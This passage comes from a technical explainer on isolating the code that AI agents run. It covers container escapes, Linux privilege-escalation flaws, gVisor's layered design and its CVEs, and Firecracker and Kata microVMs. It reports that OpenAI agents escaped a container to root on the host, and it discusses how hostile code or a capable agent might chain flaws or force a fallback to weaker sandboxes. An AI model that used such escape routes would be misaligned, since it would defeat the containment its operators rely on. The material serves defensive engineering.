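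A container's configuration affects how much its other protections help against such a flaw. Bugcrowd put AI code sandboxes in its highest risk group for Copy Fail, but considered normal patching fast enough where a seccomp filter or similar rule already blocked the encryption interface. An engineer at Red Hat tried to use the flaw to break out of a container on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. According to Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends*, the engineer became root inside the container almost immediately but couldn't reach the host. The test shows that a vulnerable kernel doesn't always allow an immediate escape, but it was one person's attempt on their employer's product, and a more determined attacker might succeed.

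SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and gain root access on the host.

The best evidence on how many such flaws exist also comes from OpenAI. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a single automated run that validated 948 local privilege escalation flaws in Linux and generated patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the run used an unreleased computer security model.

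Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, summarizes how the agents divided the work. Scouts chose parts of the kernel's source code that looked worth auditing, and analysts searched them for suspicious logic. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. A last group tested whether each reproduced flaw could overcome the kernel's defences and give an ordinary user root, and 948 (55%) could. The agents also drafted patches for people to review.

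Each working flaw cost about $1,280 on average, which many criminals could afford, and an attacker needs only one. Finding a single flaw from scratch would cost more, because the run spread the expense of searching the kernel over hundreds of finds. Still, the old assumption that only well-funded attackers have unknown kernel exploits looks hard to defend.

The 948 flaws let an ordinary account gain root. A process in a container can usually do less than an ordinary account, because its seccomp filter blocks some system calls and it may lack access to the devices involved, so it can't exploit some of the flaws. If only one in twenty worked from inside a well-configured container, about 47 would still be exploitable.

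Patches reduce the number, but only on machines whose operators install them. A draft patch has to pass review, get into a kernel release, reach the distributions and then usually wait for a restart. Once it is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw on machines that don't have it yet. The volume of fixes also makes it harder for operators to keep up. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, up from about 500 for several years. The kernel developers catalogue bugs liberally, so most of these are probably not routes to root, but an operator can't easily tell which ones are. OpenAI also found that stronger models find more flaws, which suggests that the run didn't find them all.

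These results also weaken the case for rootless mode as a defense against flaws in the runtime. Rootless mode limits escaped code to an ordinary account, but iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* takes its title from the lesson of the OpenAI study. If that is right, an attacker who escapes into the developer's account on an unpatched machine needs only one more exploit to control it, though rootless mode does make that second exploit necessary.

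### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces can make a kernel flaw easier to reach, so some security engineers prefer to disable them for ordinary users.

Whoever creates a user namespace has every capability inside it, so an ordinary user can create one, add a network namespace, and act as its network administrator. The kernel keeps the changes away from the host's network, but it runs the same code for packet filters and traffic rules as it does for the host's root user. Much of this code dates from when only root could call it, and it had less scrutiny for attacks by hostile users.

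A researcher at the security company Star Labs used AI to help find and exploit a flaw in the kernel's traffic-control code. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* lists user namespaces among the attack's requirements. OVSwrap, a 13-year-old flaw in the kernel's part of the virtual networking software Open vSwitch, may be a similar case. Gayathri G (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-64531* that a user could exploit it to become root without having the network administrator's capability on the host. That fits an attacker who gets the capability inside a user namespace. Some distributions restrict user namespaces for such reasons. Ubuntu, for example, limits which programs may create them with full capabilities.

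The runc flaws support the case for user namespaces, because a namespace caused the write that would have taken over the host to fail. Without a user namespace, root in the container is root on the host, and any mistake in the runtime could let an attacker take over the host. Turning user namespaces off also pushes people back to a daemon that runs as root, or to running the agent's commands with no sandbox.

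The two sides are partly talking about different programs. Rootless mode requires that the developer's account, but not the npm script, can create a user namespace. The runtime can remove the network capability before the script starts, and a seccomp filter can stop the script from regaining it by creating another user namespace. Docker's defaults do both. The script then gains little extra access to the kernel, and the ID mapping still protects the host.

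The remaining risk comes from programs outside the containers, which can create user namespaces freely. A machine that only runs an agent's sandboxes has few such programs, and rootless mode with a strict filter seems clearly better there than an ordinary container. On a server that many people log in to, `userns-remap` has an advantage. The daemon creates the namespaces as root, so the administrator can forbid everyone else to create them. The drawback is that the daemon and the runtime both run as root.

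### Process sandboxes without images

A developer whose agent runs dozens of short commands a minute may not want a container for each. Some tools confine a single command without an image or a daemon.

bubblewrap is a small launcher that builds namespaces out of folders already on the host. It could run `npm install` with the host's own copy of Node.js mounted read-only, the project folder writable and the rest of the home folder absent. It can also apply a seccomp filter. Its control over the network is coarse. The command can have the host's network or none, and Wang and Zheng, whose paper on Sandlock compares the two, note that bubblewrap has no rules for individual servers.

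Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process permanently give up access rights for itself and every program it starts. It needs neither root nor namespaces. The process lists the folders it will read or write, and the kernel refuses access to any others. Because the kernel checks the file that a path leads to, Landlock can protect an SSH key where a seccomp filter can't. Later versions added limits on TCP ports and on signals to processes outside the sandbox.

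Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines Landlock with a seccomp filter and a supervisor, which is an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces rules that are fixed before the command starts, such as which folders it can write to and which system calls are always forbidden. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does. When a system call needs such a decision, the kernel pauses the command and waits for the supervisor's reply.

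A Sandlock rule might, for example, allow `npm install` to contact only the npm registry. Sandlock looks up the registry's address once, at the start, so an attacker can't get around the rule by later pointing the name at a different machine. When the install script tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses it, and Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination address from the script's memory and checks it. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address and a duplicate of the script's socket. Letting the script's own call proceed would be unsafe because the kernel would read the address from the script's memory again, and another thread could have changed it after the check.

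The supervisor can't start a program on the script's behalf in the same way. To inspect a new program's command line, Sandlock freezes every process that could alter the memory holding it, and refuses the call if it can't. The agent's software can use this inspection to detect that installation has ended and testing is about to begin, and cut off the network from then on. Wang and Zheng caution against treating the command line as a security boundary, since hostile code can rename a forbidden program or bring its own version. Cutting off the network still works even if the code does this.

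Sandlock's developers tested ten fixed cases in which it should allow or refuse an action, and it behaved correctly in all of them. These tests show that the rules work, but not how well they withstand someone trying to get around them. Sandlock is attractive mostly because it is convenient. It adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command and avoids the complicated setup in which runc went wrong.

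The paper is frank about the limits:

- Besides kernel flaws, Sandlock doesn't defend against hardware attacks such as Spectre or attempts to exhaust the kernel's shared resources.
- It needs Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to start on anything older.
- It limits memory without cgroups, by adding up the address space that a program requests. This misses some kinds of growth, so it is good enough for a buggy program but weaker than cgroups against a hostile one.
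- It can restrict which pages of an encrypted website a command may request only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies.
- It can discard a command's changes to files, but can't take back what the command has sent over the network.

The supervisor also runs under the developer's account and handles requests from hostile code, so a bug in it could expose everything the developer owns. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for services that run code from customers who may attack one another.

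## gVisor: a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program

All the containers described so far let the untrusted program call the host's kernel directly. gVisor puts another kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, is a Go program that reimplements Linux, including process management, memory, file systems and networking. The Sentry acts as the sandboxed program's kernel but runs on the host as an ordinary process with very few rights.

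Docker and Kubernetes start gVisor through a runtime named runsc, which replaces runc. An operator can check that this has worked by running `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log. Inside gVisor, it prints an invented log that begins with "Starting gVisor..." and continues with jokes such as "Committing treasure map to memory". The gVisor developers warn that their sandbox can't help if an attack on the container software makes it start the container without gVisor, so a controller could run the same check before each call.

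### Three system calls

Suppose `npm install` runs in gVisor. Node.js, the program that executes npm, requests its process ID with the system call `getpid`. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel acts on it and passes it to the Sentry, which looks up Node.js in its own table of the sandbox's processes and returns the ID. The ID is valid only inside the sandbox, whose programs don't appear in the host's list of running programs.

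Other calls need some help from the host. If one sandboxed program waits for data from another, the Sentry may have to wait too, using the host's `futex` call, which lets threads wait for one another. The sandboxed program indirectly causes this host call but doesn't choose the call or its arguments. This blocks a common method of attack, since many kernel exploits depend on carefully chosen arguments.

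Next, npm opens `package.json`, which lists the project's dependencies. The file is on the host's disk, and the Sentry normally lacks permission to open host files, so it sends a request to the Gofer, a helper process that manages the container's files and has slightly more permissions. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor, which lets the Sentry read and write that one file directly.

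Operators can choose how much the Sentry relies on the Gofer for file access. In the strictest setting, the Gofer performs every file operation. In the loosest, called directfs, the Sentry opens files itself, which avoids an exchange between the two processes each time.

| Setting | Opens the file | Reads and writes it | What an attacker who controls the Sentry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gofer only | Gofer | Gofer | Send requests to the Gofer |
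| Descriptors from the Gofer | Gofer | Sentry | Use open files directly and ask the Gofer for more |
| directfs | Sentry | Sentry | Open the container's files directly, using more of the host kernel's file code |

In all three settings, the sandboxed code can reach only the files that the operator has given to the container. If these include the developer's home folder, the malicious install script can read the SSH keys through the Sentry. The `runsc do` command, which the gVisor developers provide for quick tests, makes this mistake easy because it gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire file system by default. A developer who copies it from the documentation into a controller exposes every secret on the machine to the sandboxed code, despite the strong boundary around the sandbox.

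The install script then sends what it has found to a server on the internet. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel would create a socket, the endpoint of a network connection, and handle the connection. In gVisor, the socket exists only inside the Sentry. The Sentry's own network stack divides the data into packets, adds the addresses and writes the packets to a virtual Ethernet device, and the host forwards them from there. The script therefore can't reach a flaw in the host's socket code, though the host still processes the packets.

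gVisor does not stop the keys from leaving the machine. Its security documentation makes operators responsible for restricting network destinations with rules outside the sandbox. Operators can also turn on host networking, in which the Sentry creates real sockets on the host. This is usually faster, but it exposes much of the host kernel code that gVisor's separate network stack otherwise keeps out of reach. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that if an attacker then takes over the host through a flaw in Linux networking, the project regards it as a flaw in Linux.

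### Intercepting every call

The program's code runs directly on the processor, so gVisor needs a way to stop it at each system call. It supports two mechanisms for this, which the developers call platforms.

Systrap, the default, uses a seccomp filter that lets none of the program's system calls through. The host's kernel stops each call and sends the process a signal. A small piece of gVisor code in the process receives the signal and passes the call's details to the Sentry through shared memory. The Sentry works out the result, and the program continues as if Linux had handled the call.

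The KVM platform uses the processor's support for virtual machines instead. The program runs at the least privileged level of a virtual machine, and the Sentry receives its system calls as a guest kernel would. gVisor (2023) describes the Sentry as both the guest operating system and the virtual machine monitor. The Sentry doesn't imitate any hardware, so there is no virtual disk or network card for the program to attack.

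KVM is the faster choice on a physical machine, but most cloud customers rent virtual machines, where KVM needs nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against nested virtualization in production because it is slow and has been a source of security problems. Systrap needs no virtualization support, so it suits rented machines better. Google's managed Kubernetes service uses a third, custom platform, according to gVisor's *Production guide*, so gVisor may perform differently there than in other installations.

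On both platforms, intercepted calls never continue to the host's kernel. Sandlock takes the same precaution for network connections, so that another thread can't change the address after the check. gVisor does this for every system call, so it has to reimplement most of Linux.

The same rule is why a program gets an error when it makes a call that the Sentry has no code for. Passing the call to the host would let more programs run, but it would expose the host's kernel to the untrusted program again, probably in its more specialized parts. Those parts have a poor security record. For example, io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, accounts for ten of the flaws in the project's own list of serious vulnerabilities. gVisor turns io_uring off by default and supports only its basic operations when an operator turns it on.

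### Where programs slow down or fail

An ordinary system call goes into the kernel and straight back to the program. With systrap, the same call goes through the host's kernel to the Sentry, sometimes from there to the Gofer or back to the host, and then returns to the program. This hardly slows a Python script that multiplies matrices, because calculation needs no system calls. `npm install` is close to the worst case, because it unpacks thousands of small files and has to open, write and close each one.

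Network traffic can be slow for the same reason. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) reports that in tests of Redis, a database that answers many small requests over the network, performance depended largely on the speed of system calls.

The Sentry also leaves more caching to the host than a guest kernel does. A virtual machine's kernel keeps data it has read from the disk in its own memory, which makes a second read fast but can leave two copies in the host's memory. The Sentry's approach saves memory but makes some programs run more slowly. gVisor can also return memory to the host while the sandbox is running.

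Old benchmarks may not reflect gVisor's current performance. Most of the measurements in its *Performance Guide* used ptrace, an earlier platform with "the highest structural costs by far". Systrap replaced ptrace as the default in mid-2023, and the *Platform Guide* says the project no longer supports ptrace.

Outright failures are less common than one might expect from a reimplementation of Linux. The developers run the regression tests of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go on each release, so most programs in these languages work. Where a newer system call is missing, software can often fall back on an older one that does the same job. gVisor's *Applications* lists the main gaps:

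- A program in the sandbox can't use KVM, so an agent can't start a virtual machine there, for example to run a phone emulator at a usable speed.
- The Sentry can't mount disks or disk images in common formats such as ext4. The host can mount them and share the files.
- Firewall rules work only in part. The aim is to support what Docker needs and not necessarily more.
- Custom hardware generally doesn't work, apart from NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.
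- The Sentry counts the processor time and memory of groups of processes within the sandbox but doesn't enforce limits on them. Limits on the sandbox as a whole do work, because the host enforces those.

The last gap hardly matters if each call has its own sandbox, but in a sandbox that serves a whole session, one runaway command can take the memory that other commands need.

The controller also needs a rule for calls that fail because of such a gap. Retrying them in a microVM is safer than retrying them in an ordinary container. The command will probably work in an ordinary container, but hostile code could use an unsupported feature on purpose to get moved to that weaker sandbox.

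### The second layer

gVisor's design allows for the possibility that an attacker takes over the Sentry. The Sentry is a large program that handles hostile input, after all. Before any untrusted code runs, runsc therefore confines the Sentry with the same Linux features that containers use.

A seccomp filter limits the Sentry to a short list of host system calls for tasks such as waiting, setting timers and managing files that are already open. In the standard configuration, the Sentry can't start a program on the host, connect to a server or create a socket, and it can't open a file unless directfs is on. It also runs in a user namespace with minimal capabilities and, without directfs, has an empty file system.

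The Sentry's filter can be much stricter than the one around an ordinary container because it only has to allow the system calls that the Sentry itself needs. Docker's default filter has to suit every program someone might run in a container, so it allows most of the kernel's system calls. The sandboxed program can still open files and make connections, since the Sentry provides those functions without calling the host's versions.

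An attacker who breaks only the first layer can run code in the Sentry process. That code can access the memory of every program in the sandbox, the sandbox's open files, the connection to the Gofer and the virtual network device. It can also make the permitted host calls directly, with arguments the attacker chooses. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the part of the host kernel those calls use or in the Gofer.

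How much an attacker gains from the first step, taking over the Sentry, depends on what else is in the sandbox. If the sandbox serves a single `npm install`, the malicious script could already read nearly everything there. If it is a session sandbox that runs different tools under separate user accounts, the attacker can bypass that separation and read all the tools' data. If the sandbox contains nothing valuable, the takeover mainly helps the attacker prepare an attack on the host.

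Setting up the second layer also requires some trust, because runsc normally starts with administrator rights to configure the network, then restarts itself without them. A sandbox with no network never needs these rights, so a tool that only processes local files can run in a rootless gVisor sandbox.

### A record of 109 flaws

The gVisor project publishes a list of serious vulnerabilities and says whether its sandbox would have stopped each one. In August 2026 the list had 109 entries, and gVisor had defended against 105 of them, or about 96%. That included all 28 from 2025 and 24 of the 25 from 2026. Fragnesia, one of the Linux flaws from the previous section, was among those it stopped.

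The project compiled this list about its own product, so it could have picked only favourable cases. It says that the list isn't comprehensive and concentrates on flaws in the security bulletins of Google Kubernetes Engine, which offers gVisor as an option. Using the bulletins is a reasonable safeguard against selective reporting, because Google has to warn its customers about a flaw whether or not gVisor stops it. But the bulletins reflect what Google's machines run, so they could omit flaws in components that Google doesn't use.

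Also, "defended" means only that gVisor stops an attack from taking over the host. The list includes a memory error in curl, a program for downloading files, and the unsafe loading of AI models that contain Python code. Attackers can still use either one to run code inside the sandbox.

The larger problem is that most of the entries are flaws in Linux. gVisor is designed to keep programs away from the Linux kernel, so a high score on such a list follows almost automatically. A fair comparison would also need a count of flaws in the Sentry and the Gofer, weighted by how hard they are to find, which nobody has.

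Perot and Chen (2026), two of gVisor's developers at Google, cite the list in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* as evidence that gVisor is "empirically-equivalent" in security to a virtual machine. That seems about right for the listed flaws. According to the list, a virtual machine would have prevented two of the four flaws that gVisor didn't stop, both involving graphics processors. It would not have prevented Retbleed, a processor flaw, or a 2021 error in how runc prepared a container's files, which runsc shared. The list also includes Januscape, a flaw through which a virtual machine's guest could attack its host, among those gVisor stopped. A difference this small is weak evidence about which design has more undiscovered flaws of its own.

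One entry, GhostLock, shows how the two layers depend on each other. It was a flaw in the kernel code behind `futex`, a system call that the Sentry itself makes on the host. The list counts it as defended, presumably because the sandboxed program can't choose the call's arguments. But an attacker who controls the Sentry can choose them, and then only the Sentry's seccomp filter might block the attack.

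The list is most useful to operators for judging how urgently they need to patch. If gVisor prevents sandboxed code from reaching 24 of 25 serious flaws, a team that struggles with the volume of Linux fixes can usually wait for its normal maintenance window instead of restarting every machine the same night.

### gVisor's own flaws

Two flaws in gVisor became public in the autumn of 2026. *Google Gvisor*, stack.watch's page of vulnerability records, lists their severity scores as 8.5 and 8.8 out of ten, but only one lets code escape the sandbox.

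In CVE-2026-95702, a use-after-free error, the Sentry's file system code kept using memory after releasing it. An attacker with normal rights in the container could run code in the Sentry process, but the host's seccomp filter and namespaces still confined that process. Under the project's reporting policy, a flaw is an escape only if it affects the host beyond both layers, so this one doesn't qualify. The policy describes a Sentry exploit as "a notable bug, but by itself insufficient". Release 20260831.0 fixes the flaw.

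This type of error is a little surprising, because Go is memory-safe and normally prevents it. The developers say using Go removes the largest class of flaws found in a guest Linux kernel. But a kernel also has to give programs memory and take it back, and the Sentry does this without Go's automatic checks, so such errors can still occur.

The release, numbered by its date, came out on 31 August, and the flaw became public on 9 October. Operators who updated regularly therefore had more than five weeks to install the release before the flaw was public. Because the flaw did not break the second layer, even those who updated late had some protection, provided that the attacker had no suitable kernel exploit.

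CVE-2026-96812 was in the Gofer, which exposed a host device that it should have kept out of the sandbox. An attacker could use the device to run code on the host as root. This is a sandbox escape in both the ordinary sense and the project's. The attacker needed control over the container image, and the host had to have CUSE, a Linux feature that lets ordinary programs act as hardware devices, enabled. Commit 573a9e73cf844f in gVisor's source code fixes the flaw. Operators who can't update at once can turn off CUSE if they don't need it, and should run only images they trust.

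The conditions resemble those of the runc flaws of November 2025, so replacing runc with gVisor would not have made it safe for an agent to build and run an image from a stranger's repository.

The Gofer flaw also qualifies the developers' statement that an attacker must exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel. The attacker needed neither. A rough formula has to include both routes:

**P(escape) ≈ P(Sentry flaw) × P(usable host flaw, given control of the Sentry) + P(flaw that bypasses the Sentry)**

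Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attacker in 50 has a working flaw in the Sentry and one in 20 of those also has a host flaw that works through the Sentry's filter. The first term is then 1 in 1,000. If one attacker in 500 has a flaw in the Gofer or in runsc, the second term is twice as large, and making the Sentry twice as secure would cut the total risk by only a sixth. The helper programs are much smaller than the Sentry, but they deserve at least as much scrutiny.

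The first term may also be larger than it looks, because a capable AI agent that has broken into the Sentry is more likely than an average attacker to break through the kernel too, even though the two layers share no code. OpenAI's run that found 948 ways to gain root in Linux suggests that such an agent would have plenty of attacks to try, although the Sentry's filter presumably blocks many of them.

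stack.watch lists only nine flaws in gVisor since 2018. The low number is partly a matter of policy. The project generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems that stay within one sandbox, so the count isn't comparable with the much more liberal one for Linux. Some of the older flaws show what a new implementation of Linux risks. Two that became public in January 2025 were in the Sentry's network stack, where weak random values let outsiders predict some connection details or recognize a particular machine. In 2018, the Sentry's seccomp filter mistakenly allowed a call that could rename files on the host, until the developers corrected it that August.

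### Access to graphics processors

An agent may need a graphics processor (GPU) to train or run a small model. Reimplementing NVIDIA's driver would be a huge task, so gVisor makes an exception to its usual design. A part of the Sentry called nvproxy forwards the program's GPU requests to the real driver in the host's kernel. gVisor's *GPU Support* says this works for most programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general calculations on GPUs, but only with certain driver versions.

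The program can therefore again reach some privileged code on the host. nvproxy limits this access by forwarding only the kinds of request it has code for, but the program may still be able to exploit a flaw in how the driver handles a permitted request. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), gVisor's original design document for nvproxy, explicitly excluded any isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. gVisor's current documentation recommends GPU sandboxes for untrusted AI code. That advice holds for attacks on the rest of the kernel but is weaker for attacks on the driver itself.

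Two of the four failures on the project's list involve GPUs, and patches have fixed both. In 2024, a flaw in the software around GPU containers let a malicious image read any file on the host. The faulty code ran outside the sandbox, so the Sentry could not stop it. In 2026, a flaw in NVIDIA GPU environments let one customer read and change other customers' data on shared hardware.

According to the list, running the containers in virtual machines would have prevented both. A virtual machine that uses a GPU is usually assigned the whole device, so the driver runs in the guest's kernel and an attacker who exploits a driver flaw gains control of only that guest. This is safer but expensive, because customers can't easily share the device.

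Few tool calls need a GPU. Shell commands, package installations and most Python scripts run without one, so a controller that creates a separate sandbox for each call can give GPU access only to the calls that need it. If the controller keeps one sandbox for the whole session and even one step needs the GPU, such as training a model, every other command can reach the GPU driver too.

### From Google to a foundation

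Google released gVisor as open-source software in 2018 and controlled it until autumn 2026, when it gave the project, including the name and trademarks, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also looks after Kubernetes. Perot and Chen announced the move on 2 October. Google's formal announcement, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026), followed on 5 November.

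gVisor has entered the foundation at its "Sandbox" level, which is the CNCF's name for its entry stage and has nothing to do with security sandboxes. It came together with Agent Substrate, a system for running large numbers of agents. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) says agents can spend 90% to 95% of an interactive session waiting. Agent Substrate saves an idle agent's memory and files, gives its place to another, and restores it in under half a second when it has work to do. It can use gVisor as the boundary around each agent.

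Perot and Chen explain why gVisor has spread less widely than they hoped. Security auditors often look for a virtual machine and don't know how to assess a kernel that runs as a program. Its users are mostly large companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which can adapt it to their needs, and a few specialized start-ups. Most cloud providers don't sell it as a service. Perot and Chen attribute this to the risk of depending on a project that one competitor controlled.

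Performance is the other obstacle. Google, Ant Group and the cloud company Modal run modified Linux kernels that make gVisor significantly faster. Everyone else uses the standard kernel, where some programs that read and write a lot of data run noticeably more slowly. The gVisor developers offered their changes to Linux, but Perot and Chen say the kernel's maintainers rejected them because gVisor belonged entirely to Google. This is only one side's account, and the maintainers may also have had technical objections, in which case a change of ownership won't be enough to get the patches accepted.

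The donation will allow people outside Google to approve changes to gVisor's code. Ant Group, Modal and the automation company Tines have committed to providing long-term maintainers. Later, the member organizations will vote on decisions, so that Google can't make them alone. Google's internal tests will also stop blocking changes, so the project will rely more on its public tests. The quality of those tests matters because bugs in gVisor can expose the host.

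Perot and Chen also want gVisor to run on ordinary desktop computers. The project recently introduced a replacement for bubblewrap. An agent tool that already uses bubblewrap could switch to it and put the Sentry between its commands and the kernel, without adopting container images. On a laptop with a standard kernel, though, developers would notice the slow file access most, because coding agents mostly run short commands that read many small files. They should time their own builds and installations before switching, since results from Google or Modal may come from a patched kernel.

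## MicroVMs: Firecracker and Kata Containers

gVisor imitates Linux, and programs fail wherever the imitation has gaps. A microVM runs an actual Linux kernel in a small virtual machine, so almost any program that works on Linux works there too. The drawback is that a hostile program can use any Linux flaw against that kernel, and many of the 948 that OpenAI's agents found could exist in a guest kernel as well. But an attacker who succeeds still has to get out of the virtual machine.

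Firecracker, which AWS released as open source in 2018, is a virtual machine monitor (VMM), the host program that sets up a virtual machine and supplies its devices. Kata Containers makes a virtual machine look like an ordinary container to software such as Kubernetes, and can use Firecracker or another VMM to run it.

### How a guest kernel runs

A kernel normally controls the whole processor, so modern processors have a guest mode that limits what a guest kernel can do. In this mode, the guest kernel can switch between programs and answer their system calls as it would on a physical machine. If it tries to do something that would affect the real machine, such as operating a device, the processor stops the guest and returns control to the host, which is called a VM exit.

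KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, manages guest mode on the host. To start a virtual machine, the VMM sets aside some of its own memory, copies a Linux kernel into it, and has KVM present it to the guest as physical memory. The VMM also creates one or more virtual processors, each running as an ordinary VMM thread. When such a thread calls KVM, the real processor enters guest mode and runs the guest's code until the next exit. KVM handles some exits itself and passes the rest to the VMM.

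Most of the isolation comes from the processor translating every address a program uses twice. The guest kernel's tables translate it into a guest physical address, and KVM's tables translate that into an address in the machine's real memory. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the guest's tables, but KVM's tables contain no entry that leads to the host's memory or to another sandbox.

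When Node.js requests its process ID in a microVM, the guest kernel handles the call without a VM exit, so no host software runs. Opening `package.json` may not involve the host either, if the guest kernel already has the file in memory. Host software has to run when data enters or leaves the virtual machine.

### What happens to a network packet

Suppose the malicious install script runs in a microVM, finds a key and sends it to a server. The guest kernel turns the data into packets, as the Sentry does in gVisor, and passes each one to its driver for virtio-net, a virtual network card. virtio is a standard for devices that exist only in software, so the driver doesn't have to operate a real card's registers. It writes the packet's location in guest memory to a shared queue and signals that there is a new entry.

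The signal causes a VM exit, and KVM wakes the part of the VMM that acts as the network card. The VMM reads the entry, checks that it points to memory belonging to the guest, and writes the packet to a TAP device, a network interface in the host's kernel that receives packets from a program instead of a cable. The host's kernel then treats the packet much like one from another machine. It applies the operator's firewall rules and, if they permit the destination, forwards the packet to the physical network card.

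To save time, the guest can leave some work to the host. For example, it may send a packet without computing its checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, and attach information that lets the host fill in the checksum later. The host's kernel then acts on information from the sandbox.

A single packet thus exposes KVM, the VMM and the host's network code to guest-controlled data. Many QEMU installations use the vhost-net kernel module, which reads the queue directly and bypasses the VMM. This is faster, but it puts any queue-handling bug in the host's kernel, whereas Firecracker handles the queue in an ordinary process.

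### What Firecracker leaves out

QEMU, the best-known general VMM, can emulate several kinds of processor and run Windows or decades-old operating systems. It offers dozens of devices to support them. AWS built Firecracker to run short jobs from many customers on one machine, and these jobs don't need many of those devices, such as a sound card.

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Many kinds of disk and network card, plus graphics, sound, USB and more | Disk, network card, a direct channel to the host, a text console and a few small extras |
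| Start of the guest | Usually through firmware, as on a PC | The VMM loads the Linux kernel directly |
| Sharing a host folder with the guest | Yes, with a helper program | No |
| Main language | C | Rust |
| Size | Well over a million lines | About 50,000 lines in 2020 |

The short device list matters most, because each device is host software that processes whatever the guest sends it. Firecracker includes a keyboard controller, for example, mainly so that the guest can restart or shut down. Rust prevents many memory errors that are common in C, though a VMM has to bypass some of the language's checks to work with guest memory. Firecracker can also limit how much data each microVM sends over the network or writes to disk, so that one sandbox can't slow down all the others.

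The difference is slightly smaller than it appears in the table. Operators can build QEMU without most of its devices or use its slimmed-down `microvm` machine type, but they have to choose these options, whereas Firecracker always comes with only a few devices.

The lack of folder sharing is inconvenient for coding agents because the controller has to copy the project into the microVM, usually as a disk image or over the network, and copy the results back. For a single risky call this is arguably an advantage, because the controller has to decide which files the call gets, and a configuration mistake can't expose the developer's live home folder.

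### The jailer

A flaw in one of the remaining devices could still let the guest take over the VMM. Firecracker includes a small program, the jailer, to limit what an attacker could do next. The jailer starts as root because several of its steps require root privileges. It clears the environment variables and closes file handles inherited from the program that started it, which guards against the kind of leak that let containers escape through runc in 2024. It puts the process in a control group and gives it a file tree with little more than the guest's kernel, its disk image and access to KVM and the TAP device. It can also place the process in its own network and process namespaces. Finally, it switches to an unprivileged user and starts Firecracker.

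Firecracker installs a seccomp filter for each of its threads before the guest's code runs. The filter allows only a few dozen host system calls and checks some of their arguments. An attacker who takes over the VMM is therefore confined to a process with few privileges and needs another vulnerability to escape it, much like an attacker who takes over gVisor's Sentry.

Firecracker can also run without the jailer, and simple examples often start it that way. The seccomp filter still applies by default, but the process has the file permissions of whoever started it, so on a laptop it can access the user's SSH keys. Operators can also weaken the jailer by using the same user ID for every microVM. An attacker who controls one VMM might then interfere with the other VMMs' files, so Firecracker's developers recommend a separate ID for each microVM.

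### Kata Containers: a container inside a virtual machine

Firecracker starts a kernel and attaches disks, but it does not support container images, which most developers already use for their tools. Kata Containers adds that support. The project began in 2017, when two earlier projects merged.

In Kubernetes, the operator defines a RuntimeClass, which connects a name such as `kata` with a runtime installed on the machines. If a pod's `runtimeClassName` field contains this name, the container software on the pod's machine starts Kata's runtime instead of runc, and the pod runs in a virtual machine. If the field is empty, the pod gets the default runtime, usually runc, and its commands run on the shared kernel without any warning. The operator can set a rule that rejects such pods. A controller can also compare the kernel version inside the sandbox with the host's, since the two normally differ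 under Kata.

To run `npm install`, the runtime starts a VMM, which boots a virtual machine containing a small guest kernel and a program called the Kata agent, which is not an AI agent. The runtime sends the Kata agent instructions over a direct channel between host and guest. The Kata agent creates the namespaces and control groups inside the guest, as runc would on the host, and starts npm in them. It passes npm's output back to the runtime, so Kubernetes can treat the result as an ordinary container.

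Kata starts one virtual machine per pod, and all containers in the pod share its guest kernel. If an operator puts the agent's web-search tool and its shell in the same pod, only an ordinary container boundary separates them. Each risky call needs its own pod to get its own kernel.

The container image is on the host, so Kata also has to make its files available to the guest. With virtio-fs, a helper process on the host opens and reads files for the guest, much like gVisor's Gofer. Kata can also attach the image as a virtual disk. The guest kernel then interprets the file system, and the host only reads and writes blocks of data. Kata has to use this method with Firecracker, which doesn't support virtio-fs.

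QEMU is the usual VMM for Kata and supports the most features. Cloud Hypervisor is written in Rust, like Firecracker, but supports virtio-fs and more devices. Dragonball is part of one version of Kata's runtime. If a provider says only that its sandboxes use Kata, readers therefore can't tell which VMM is exposed to the hostile code.

Kata's own host software can also have security flaws. In 2020, its developers fixed CVE-2020-2026 in versions 1.10.5 and 1.11.1. The flaw was in how the runtime followed links in a folder it shared with the guest. An attacker who had already taken over the guest could make the runtime mount a container's files at the wrong place on the host, which might have let them run code on the host. As with runc, the mistake happened while privileged software was preparing a container.

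In April 2026, Superuser, a publication of the OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts Kata, covered a panel of Kata, Kubernetes and NVIDIA engineers. All four panelists favoured virtual machines for agents, which is unsurprising at such an event. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, said that an agent that only summarizes text may be fine in an ordinary container, but one that runs generated code or shell commands needs a stronger boundary.

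Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA pointed out two limits. First, an operator can't rely on logs from inside the sandbox, because an attacker may control the software that writes them. Kuo said Agent Sandbox traces the life of each sandbox from outside for this reason. Second, Kata protects the host from the guest, but the host's owner can still read the guest's memory. A company that wants to process private data on somebody else's machines therefore needs confidential containers, an extension of Kata that encrypts memory while the program runs.

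### Flaws in virtual devices

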